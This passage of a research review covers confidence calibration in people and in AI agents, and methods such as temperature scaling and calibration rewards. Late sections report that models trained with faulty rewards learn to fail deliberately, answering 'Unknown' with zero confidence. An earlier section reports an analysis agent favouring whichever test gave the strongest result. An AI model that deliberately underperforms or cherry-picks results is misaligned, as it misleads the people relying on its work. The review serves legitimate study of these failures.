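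The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Their AUROC therefore rose at first, as the gap in confidence between the two groups of tasks widened, and later fell below its starting level as the gap closed. Asking the agents for another estimate after they had submitted their work improved the AUROC of several Sonnet models. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

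Results on research tasks are more encouraging. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, search the web for answers to difficult questions. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, while only 31% of the attempts succeeded, and none of the confidence measures tested had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the end, average confidence was still 65%, but the mean AUROC had reached 0.85. Like Vera's, these final estimates were much too high but useful for deciding what to recheck.

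Li and colleagues think an agent's early confidence is uninformative about its final answer because agents often abandon the approach they were judging. On one web-search test, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. The researchers counted changes by searching for phrases such as "try a different approach", a method that missed about a quarter of the changes human readers found.

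It isn't clear why final confidence was so much more informative here than in Kaddour and colleagues' study. A research question may set several conditions, and an agent can often see whether its answer meets them. Being able to test the work may also matter. Li and colleagues gave three of their models command-line tasks, where they could run commands and see the results, and the AUROC for final confidence was between 0.79 and 0.87. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the patches, not run them. The models and tasks also differed, so a fairer test would give the same reviewers the same patches with and without permission to run them.

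Flagging every research attempt with a final confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. Restarting those attempts with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong produced more correct answers than interrupting agents midway whenever their confidence dropped, and took a similar number of steps.

An agent can get a good AUROC by recognizing hard tasks, even if it doesn't notice its own mistakes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these two abilities. It describes an agent trained in a simulated environment with rewards for accurately predicting the outcome of each attempt. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, it could recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It found it harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which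 is the ability a developer needs when choosing among several attempts.

### Nine contracts

An agent that fails repeatedly and is told of each failure should become less confident. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do so by offering them nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for faulty code. Before accepting or declining each contract, it estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it did the job and was told the result, which stayed in the conversation.

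Half the tasks came from a set that every model had solved in earlier tests, and half from a set that every model had failed. The instructions warned that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

Some models nevertheless made better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned almost no profit. Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to accepting fewer contracts, because the models became only slightly better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

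A model can earn more by being more selective, even if it gets no better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones. Suppose half the tasks offered are possible, and the model gains $1 for each possible task it accepts and loses $1 for each impossible one. If it accepts 90% of the possible tasks and 70% of the impossible ones, it earns an average of 10 cents per offer (0.5 × $0.90 − 0.5 × $0.70). If it accepts 70% of the possible tasks and 30% of the impossible ones, it earns 20 cents. It can make this change with the same ranking of tasks by requiring a higher estimated chance of success before it accepts.

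The models mostly acted on their stated estimates. They were also somewhat risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could lead to many more refusals. But a model got no feedback on the contracts it declined, just as Ruth got none on the applicants she rejected.

This experiment tested mixed feedback, which is very different from months of praise. It used each of the 512 orders of possible and impossible tasks once, and the results average over them. Only two of those orders begin with eight possible tasks, too few to show the effect of a long run of successes. A first step would be to compare estimates for the fifth contract between the 32 orders that begin with four possible tasks and the 32 that begin with four impossible ones.

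### Twenty rounds of "correct"

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, came closer to testing unbroken praise. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini attempted each problem 20 times. In one condition, the researchers told the models after every attempt that the answer was correct, whether or not it was. In another, they always said it was incorrect. The table shows the accuracy in each condition's best round on 30 competition maths problems (AIME 2025) and 198 expert-written science questions (GPQA Diamond).

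| Feedback after each attempt | GPT-5 mini, maths | o4-mini, maths | GPT-5 mini, science | o4-mini, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 93.3% | 91.1% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Always "correct" | 90.0% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Constant praise lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the maths problems by almost 18 points but had little effect on GPT-5 mini's. Tu and colleagues say that consistently positive feedback tends to cause overconfidence, because models accept their first answers without rechecking them. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure confidence. Being told that an answer is correct is a good reason to keep it, even for a model whose estimate of its own ability hasn't changed. Constant criticism also lowered accuracy, and on the science questions it lowered o4-mini's more than praise did.

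The models also received praise for the same problem 20 times, whereas Ines received it for a series of new jobs. A better test would be to praise a model for 20 different tasks, then ask how likely it is to succeed at the next one. Another copy would do the same tasks without feedback.

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in sessions of 50 multiple-choice questions on 20 subjects. A simulated user responded to the answers with a mixture of praise and criticism, sometimes wrongly and sometimes without a clear verdict. The model then estimated its accuracy in each subject. For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were less accurate than the ones they made without seeing any session history.

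Several newer models underestimated their accuracy. Without a history, GPT-5.5's estimates were about 6 points too low on average, Claude Opus 4.7's were 23 points too low, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were 68 points too low. All three answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, which left little room for overestimation. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 61% of the time and overestimated its accuracy by 25 points. This resembles the hard–easy effect in people, so the newer models' low estimates on easy questions don't show that they would avoid overconfidence on difficult software.

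The models misjudged their accuracy partly because the feedback was inaccurate. When GPT-5.5 summarized a complete record of accurate verdicts, its estimates were off by about 1 point on average. When the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, the error grew to about 29 points. A model that is right 93% of the time and trusts these verdicts will estimate its accuracy at 67%, an error of 26 points. A reviewer's random mistakes make a very accurate model underconfident because most of them turn deserved praise into criticism.

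### Would another analysis agree?

Some work has no test that can settle whether it succeeded. A data analysis can look careful and still depend on arbitrary choices, such as which variables to include. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's conclusions varied when it repeated an analysis. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. One question was whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

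For each question, the agent ran 100 analyses with small changes that shouldn't have mattered, such as replacing column names with generic labels. It ran another 100 on data that had been shuffled to remove any real relationship. For each of the 11 questions, at least one analysis of the unshuffled data supported a yes, but for six of them the full set of results didn't. Even with shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship, either because it misinterpreted statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

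A supervising agent then read each analysis and predicted how many of 100 repetitions would give a more positive answer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the actual shares (1 would be a perfect match in order), and 0.18 when the data were shuffled. Most predictions fell between 30 and 70. An agent that always predicted 50 would be right on average, because on average about half of a set of analyses are more positive than one picked at random, but it would never identify an unusual result. The supervising agent was poor at telling unusual results from typical ones, which was a bigger problem here than overconfidence.

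For most of the 11 questions, about five runs were enough to show whether the agent's conclusion was stable, but the three most ambiguous questions needed far more. A stable conclusion can still be wrong if every analysis makes the same mistake. Human analysts disagree too. When Rewolinski and colleagues scored 29 human reports on the red-card question, 76% supported a yes answer, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses, and the human answers were more evenly spread.

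## Can people be trained to state accurate confidence?

People can learn to state their confidence more accurately, and a few hours of practice can be enough. But much of what they learn seems to be giving lower numbers, which helps only if they were overconfident. There is less evidence that training helps them tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

Anyone who trains people to state probabilities needs a way to score them, and a badly chosen score can teach people to exaggerate.

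### Scores that make honesty pay

Suppose Karim believes that a manual he has just translated has a 60% chance of being sound. Call this chance p. His agency asks him to state a probability, q, and charges him the squared difference between q and the outcome, as the Brier score does. He pays (1 − q)² if the manual is sound and q² if it isn't, so his average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

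His report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only if he reports exactly what he believes. If he believes 60%, his average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.33 for saying 90%. The squared rule is a proper scoring rule because his average penalty is lowest when he reports what he believes.

The table compares it with two other rules. Under the *logarithmic rule*, the penalty is −ln of the probability he gave to what happened, which is also the loss that language models are pretrained to minimize. Under the *linear rule*, the penalty is the absolute difference between q and the outcome.

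| What Karim says when p is 60% | Squared rule | Logarithmic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | Infinite | 0.40 |

Karim does best under the linear rule by claiming to be certain. Each extra point of confidence improves his score by a point if the manual is sound and worsens it by a point if it isn't, and he thinks it is probably sound. The same is true for anyone who is more than 50% sure.

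Under both the squared and logarithmic rules, people get their best expected score by stating their true confidence, but the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The squared rule's penalty for a wrong answer is 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, while the logarithmic rule's is 3.0 and 4.6. At 100% confidence the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so no number of good answers can offset a single wrong one. The logarithmic rule may suit work in which a confident mistake would be a disaster, but it makes the score very sensitive to one careless entry.

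The squared rule gives people only a weak incentive to correct an answer that is already close to the honest one. Karim loses just 0.01 by saying 70% instead of his honest 60%. Cautious people who are paid in cash may also be tempted to stay close to 50%, because that makes their earnings more predictable. Prims and Moore instead paid participants in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Someone who only wants the best chance of winning has no reason to move toward 50%.

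A proper scoring rule alone can't correct a belief that someone honestly holds. If Ines says 90% for every passage, she expects an average penalty of 0.09. Only 70% of her passages are error-free, so her average penalty is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. Because she believes the 90%, she has no reason to change her answer until she sees the score and works out what it means.

The p(1 − p) term also rewards knowing which work is more likely to be sound. If Karim learned to tell which half of his manuals had a 90% chance of being sound and which half had a 30% chance, his average penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.15, even though 60% of all his manuals would still be sound.

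### When the verdict is wrong

A scoring rule compares Karim's number with a verdict, so it rewards him for predicting the verdict, whether or not the verdict is true. His lenient clients miss half of the faulty manuals, so they praise 80% of his work although only 60% of it is sound. If the agency scores him against his clients' verdicts, his average penalty is

$$(q-0.8)^2 + 0.16$$

The agency's scoring now gives him a penalty of 0.20 for honestly stating 60% confidence and 0.16 for stating 80%. If he were scored against the truth, the penalties would be 0.24 for 60% and 0.28 for 80%. The agency is therefore rewarding him for being 20 points overconfident, and would do so under any proper scoring rule.

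Karim's numbers may still rank his manuals correctly. A manual with probability p of being sound earns praise with probability p + (1 − p)f, where f is the chance that clients praise a faulty manual. The chance of praise rises with p, but the ranking is reliable only if f is the same for every manual. Suppose clients catch every fault in short manuals but miss 80% of the faulty long ones. A short manual with a 70% chance of being sound then has a 70% chance of praise, while a long one with a 50% chance of being sound has a 90% chance. Karim would score better by giving the long manual the higher number, even though it is less likely to be sound.

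If the agency knew f, it could correct the score by counting praise as 1 and criticism as −f/(1 − f), which is −1 when f is 0.5. Karim's average verdict would then be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the squared penalty would be lowest when he said 60%. This correction makes each score noisier, raising the unavoidable part of the penalty from 0.24 to 0.64, and the agency would still need an honest check to find f.

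### Learning to use the scale

Training can change how people put numbers on their confidence, how hard they look for reasons they may be wrong, and how much they know about the subject. Ines could learn to say 70% where she used to say 90%, which would remove her overconfidence without changing how she ranks her passages by confidence. She could search each passage for mistakes before giving a number, which might lower her confidence most in the faulty ones. Or she could study the subject and make fewer mistakes.

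The number scale is the easiest of these to change. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who practises on hundreds of factual statements and finds that she is right only 65% of the time when she says 80%. She can then say 65% whenever she has the feeling she used to call 80%.

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 training sessions. Each session had 200 questions, followed by detailed feedback on how their probabilities compared with their results. People improved a lot, but almost all of the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

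A batch of 200 answers is large enough to show whether a person's confidence is consistently too high or too low. If she uses six confidence levels from 50% to 100% equally often, she gives about 33 answers at each. At the 80% level, a calibrated person's accuracy would typically vary by about 7 points by chance, so a result of 65% would be hard to dismiss as bad luck. With 20 answers in all, she would have only three or four at that level and could learn very little from them.

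The speed of the improvement suggests that people were relabelling their feelings of confidence. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for organizations, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results support feedback more than repetition, since ten more sessions brought little further improvement.

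Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, also found that the amount of practice made no clear difference to people's confidence. The experiment trained 842 people online in an unfamiliar maths task, but it didn't test calibration training. Those who practised without feedback seem to have become less sure of how they would do on the test, so practice doesn't automatically make people more confident.

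Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. If people had learned only what "80%" means, the training should have helped with any subject. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took the limited carryover as a sign that misuse of the number scale isn't the whole problem.

### A retest months later

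Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their 24 trainees three to twelve months after the training. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) compares them with 12 untrained people and eight experts: the two researchers, two of their assistants and four other psychologists who studied probability judgments. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more people. The researchers asked the trainees and the experts, but not the untrained group, to be as well calibrated as possible.

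| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Penalty for miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Share of answers given 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Change in confidence for a 10-point change in accuracy | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The trainees were still much more careful about claiming certainty than untrained people, and their penalty for miscalibration was half as large. Every one of the experts was underconfident, because they knew so much about overconfidence.

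But the last row suggests that the training hadn't taught people to recognize hard questions. A perfect judge would be 10 points less confident on questions where their accuracy was 10 points lower. The trainees' confidence fell by only 3 points, no better than the untrained group's. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trainees might have been lucky. The trainees had got 67% of the questions right in their last round of training, so the caution that suited those questions also suited this test. On easier questions, the untrained group might have looked better calibrated than the trainees.

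### Feedback that people can ignore

Seeing which answers are right doesn't always reduce overconfidence. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to play a new lawyer predicting potential jurors' views on assisted suicide. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and how often the person attended religious services. Many participants could also click a button to see a prediction from a statistical equation, which had been right about 77% of the people whose data were used to build it.

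In the first two experiments, participants judged 120 jurors, with or without some form of feedback, and then another 60 without feedback. In the third experiment, the first round had only 60 jurors. The table shows average overconfidence in the final round.

| Type of feedback in the first round | Overconfidence without it (points) | Overconfidence with it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after each juror, no equation | 15 | 13 |
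| Right answer after each juror, equation available | 12 | 11 |
| Graph of average confidence and accuracy | 7 | 6 |
| Graph, then questions about it from memory | 10 | 6 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Participants shown the plain graph had to say, while looking at it, whether it showed overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes suspected that some people dismissed the graph, perhaps by deciding that the first set of jurors had been unusually tricky. In the enhanced version, participants had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy and how far they should adjust their confidence, and the computer made them correct any errors before continuing.

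Even then, average confidence in the final round was 74% both with and without the enhanced feedback, while accuracy was 68% with it and 64% without. People who received it looked at the equation for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group, and their answers matched its predictions more often. They seem to have become more willing to accept help, which may matter more than a modest change in their stated confidence.

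In a smaller test without the equation, the enhanced feedback lowered confidence from 75% to 71% and hardly changed accuracy. People who received it were still about 13 points overconfident, compared with 19 for those who hadn't.

People remained especially overconfident about the times they had overruled the equation. After the final round of the third experiment, those who had received the enhanced feedback thought they had been right in 54% of these cases, but they had been right in only about 20%.

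In the second experiment, Sieck and Arkes also asked some participants, after every 40 jurors, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. These participants later consulted the equation more, and their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones somewhat better. Their overconfidence didn't fall, so an exercise can improve discrimination without improving calibration.

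In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) tested whether calibration and discrimination are separate skills by giving some people feedback on their own performance and others feedback about the subject. The performance feedback reduced overconfidence.

### Reasons to doubt an answer

Koriat and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence without feedback. They thought people look for evidence supporting an answer and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, people answered ten general-knowledge questions in the usual way. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against both options.

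Writing down reasons cut average overconfidence among the 68 people in the analysis from 9.1 points to 2.8. This worked about as well as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's hours of practice with feedback, which cut overconfidence from 6.3 points to 2.0 on questions of similar difficulty. However, most of the improvement came from a 4.0-point rise in accuracy, which could have been due to chance. Confidence fell by only 2.3 points.

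A second experiment tested which kind of reason mattered. After choosing an answer, participants wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons written down | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One for the answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One against the answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Only the people who wrote a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated, and even their fall in average overconfidence was not statistically significant. The improvement may also look larger than it should, because Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in this group who had mostly written reasons *for* their answers and who may have most needed help.

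Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1982 forecasting study that found no such benefit, and a report that an unknown number of unpublished studies also failed to find one. Listing objections doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence, but it takes little effort and may uncover real mistakes, as it sometimes did for the models that Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs.

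### Professionals in training

Commercial courses combine several of these methods. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after an online course by the company Hubbard Decision Research. The course takes three to four hours and includes six calibration tests with feedback.

It also teaches a method called the *equivalent bet*. An analyst who says she is 80% sure imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her number. If she prefers to bet on her answer, she should raise it. She then imagines that her answer has turned out to be wrong and tries to explain why.

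Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of large cities and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They started out overconfident about their ranges, and the course made them much better calibrated on those. But it made them even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions.

After the course, the analysts were still at least 14 points overconfident about their ranges and at least 12 points underconfident on the true-or-false questions. These errors nearly cancelled out, leaving an average overconfidence of 1 point across both tasks, down from 21 before the course. Their accuracy on the true-or-false questions also fell from 80% to 76%, which on its own would have made them less underconfident.

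If the analysts had become better at judging what they knew, their confidence should have gone down on one task and up on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made them less confident. The analysts who improved most on one task weren't those who improved most on the other, which fits this explanation. Kelly and Mandel also point out that the course pays far more attention to overconfidence than to underconfidence. The study had no control group, but a general effect of taking a second test wouldn't easily explain why one task improved and the other got worse.

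*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance. Two minutes is too short to learn much about world affairs, so the training probably changed how the officials used probabilities.

Evidence from forecasting tournaments is more useful in one respect, because the questions concerned real events whose outcomes nobody knew yet. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Forecasters who took a training module of less than an hour had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than a control group's.

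If the control group's average Brier score was 0.20, the training would have lowered scores by 0.012 to 0.022, about as much as removing 11 to 15 percentage points of overconfidence from every forecast. But forecasters could make the same gain by getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the two can't be told apart from a Brier score alone. Kelly and Mandel cite research by Moore and colleagues (2017) in which forecasters whose training included feedback on their performance were better calibrated because they were less overconfident. That suggests at least part of the benefit came from reduced overconfidence. The tournament researchers left open which parts of their module had worked.

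### Why weather forecasters do well

Most experts are no better calibrated than other people, but Kelly and Mandel name weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as exceptions. All three groups get prompt feedback on their judgments. Prims and Moore cite Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's 1977 work on weather forecasting as evidence that plenty of practice with clear, immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence.

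A forecaster who gives the chance of rain every day gets 365 results a year. If she rounds to the nearest 10% and uses all 11 levels from 0% to 100% equally often, she gets about 33 results at each level, roughly as many as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had after one session. A professional who makes one comparable prediction a month would need about 30 years to get 365 results.

Weather forecasting is also what Hogarth calls a "kind" learning environment, because forecasters get accurate results whether or not they expected rain. But frequent, accurate feedback isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. Students in Sieck and Arkes's study were given the answer immediately for each of 120 similar cases and stayed overconfident, and chess players can overrate themselves after years of accurate ratings. It may matter whether the feedback tests a prediction. A chess rating measures how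 well someone plays, while a weather forecaster's results can be compared with the probabilities she stated. A bridge player has to commit in advance to winning a certain number of tricks, so each hand tests her estimate of how many she can win.

These findings don't show that feedback made the experts well calibrated, because the experts weren't randomly assigned to their occupations. Sieck and Arkes describe a study in which expert bridge players were extremely well calibrated and less experienced players were overconfident. The experts may have become well calibrated through practice, but overconfident players may also lose more often and quit before becoming experts.

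Experts in other fields often predict events that share a cause, which makes their results much harder to learn from. For example, an economist might give each of 50 companies a 20% chance of going bankrupt next year because she thinks there is a 25% chance of a recession, in which 60% of them would fail, and that otherwise about 7% would. Her 20% is the right average, but she will see a failure rate of about 60% or about 7%, so she will look badly calibrated either way. Her 50 forecasts will teach her little more than one would.

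In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed mathematically that a person with consistent beliefs who learns each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she should expect to be calibrated over a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. This is a good reason not to judge the economist on one bad year. The argument is weaker for quiz questions on unrelated facts, and they suspected that the many earlier findings of overconfidence were still valid.

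### How long the benefits last

The retest of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees is the most direct evidence here that caution can last for months, but it included only 15 people, and the researchers compared them with a separate untrained group. Most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their second test within five days of finishing the course. The tournament module's advantage persisted across four years of competitions, but forecasters also improved with practice, so the results don't show how long the benefit of an hour of training would last for someone who then stopped forecasting.

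A better study would train a random half of a group and test everyone after a month, six months and a year, using both easy and hard questions from familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If the trainees had only learned to subtract ten points from their stated confidence, they would look well calibrated on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

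## Which methods reduce overconfidence in language models?

Developers can lower a language model's confidence after training by adjusting a single number, or they can train the model to state its confidence accurately. Training can also teach the model which answers to doubt. Both approaches work best on questions similar to those used to adjust or train the model. The evidence for training comes mostly from open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

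### One number after training

A language model gives each possible answer a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* first divides every score by the same number, T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In temperature scaling, a temperature T above 1 brings the model's probabilities closer together. With two possible answers, it raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose a model gives its answers 90% confidence but gets only 75% of them right. Its odds are 9 to 1, and setting T to 2 changes them to 3 to 1, or 75%. To find T, the developer tries different values on questions with known answers and keeps the value that gives the best logarithmic score. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

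Temperature scaling corrects the overall level of confidence but can't make confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. With two options, it keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. With more options, the order of answers to different questions can change slightly. Platt scaling has the same limit, as GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of software patches showed.

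A temperature can also become too low after further training. If training doubles the gaps between the model's scores but leaves its accuracy at 75%, answers that used to get 90% confidence now get 98.8%. The old T of 2 lowers this only to 90%, so the model is 15 points overconfident again. Entropy matching could correct this without new answers, but only because accuracy hasn't changed.

T can be wrong for new questions even if the model isn't retrained. If the original model still gives 90% on harder questions but gets only half of them right, the same T produces 75% confidence, which is 25 points too high. On easy questions that the model gets right 95% of the time, 75% is 20 points too low. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, add that methods designed for single answers, including temperature scaling, work poorly on agents' long tasks.

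A more powerful correction can also better separate right answers from wrong ones, but it may work poorly on new questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of the first model's answers were right. On the type of question it was trained on, the second model cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.07 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.66. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.24. The method required a developer to train and run two large models.

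### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a model the same reward for a right answer whether it states 51% or 99% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), in which the model states a confidence q after each answer and loses the squared error of that number. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

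$$y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected score is then p², which rises with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0.

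Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| | Before training | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, familiar task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, familiar task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
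| Accuracy, six unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six unfamiliar tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six unfamiliar tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the familiar task, but accuracy was about one point lower. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved the error to an ECE of 0.21, while RLVR increased it. An error of 0.21 is still large, and on those tasks the model's confidence in different answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

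Training on maths problems gave a similar result. ECE on maths was 0.10 with RLCR, compared with 0.26 with RLVR. RLCR lost almost no accuracy on maths, but was 1.6 points less accurate than RLVR on unfamiliar tasks. Another version was first trained to imitate a larger model's written analyses of uncertainty. It was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR.

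Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than from analysing uncertainty. When the researchers asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

RLCR requires each training answer to be marked right or wrong. In the HotpotQA training, an answer counted as right only if it matched the answer key exactly, so a correct answer in different words could be marked wrong and teach the model to be underconfident. A lenient check would teach it to be overconfident by rewarding it for predicting praise, as Karim's agency did.

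### Rewards that teach a model to fail

Replacing the squared penalty with another proper scoring rule can ruin a model's accuracy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. An honest answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

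In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to do this. They trained three small open models with different rewards. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA and on the easier problems in DeepMath, a maths dataset. Under every reward listed, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence.

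| Reward | Average for an honest 50% answer | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Squared penalty only | −0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and squared penalty (RLCR) | 0.25 | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness and double squared penalty | 0.00 | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness and log score | −0.19 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
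| Correctness and log score divided by 5.3 | 0.37 | 63% | 21% | 53% |

When models were trained with only a squared penalty on their stated confidence, accuracy fell to almost zero, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by always answering incorrectly and reporting zero confidence. Some models trained with faulty rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling RLCR's penalty meant that a model earned more reward by giving up on questions it had less than a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its accuracy fell proportionally more on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones. A developer who measured only calibration could mistake these models for successful ones.

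The danger comes from penalizing low-confidence right answers so heavily that they earn less than wrong answers given with the same confidence. Under RLCR, a right answer at confidence q earns 2q more than a wrong one, so it never earns less. Under the log reward, the difference is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below about 27% and has no lower limit. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore requires a bounded scoring rule. But dividing the log score by about 5.3 confines the problem to confidence levels below 0.5%, and the table shows no sign of harm.

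Developers can also choose a safe reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers its average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04.

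Models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident. But training can still go badly with a reward that is safe in theory. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy with this reward was close to normal on most of the tests, but only 33% on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53% with the correctness-only reward.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding correctness and calibration together makes a model less accurate. In their tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems was 32.8% after training with RLCR, which combines the two rewards, and 40.0% after training with ordinary GRPO.

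They also give a proof that the two goals conflict when a model is overconfident. The proof assumes that the model tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Making right responses more common then raises average confidence, and lowering average confidence makes right responses less common.

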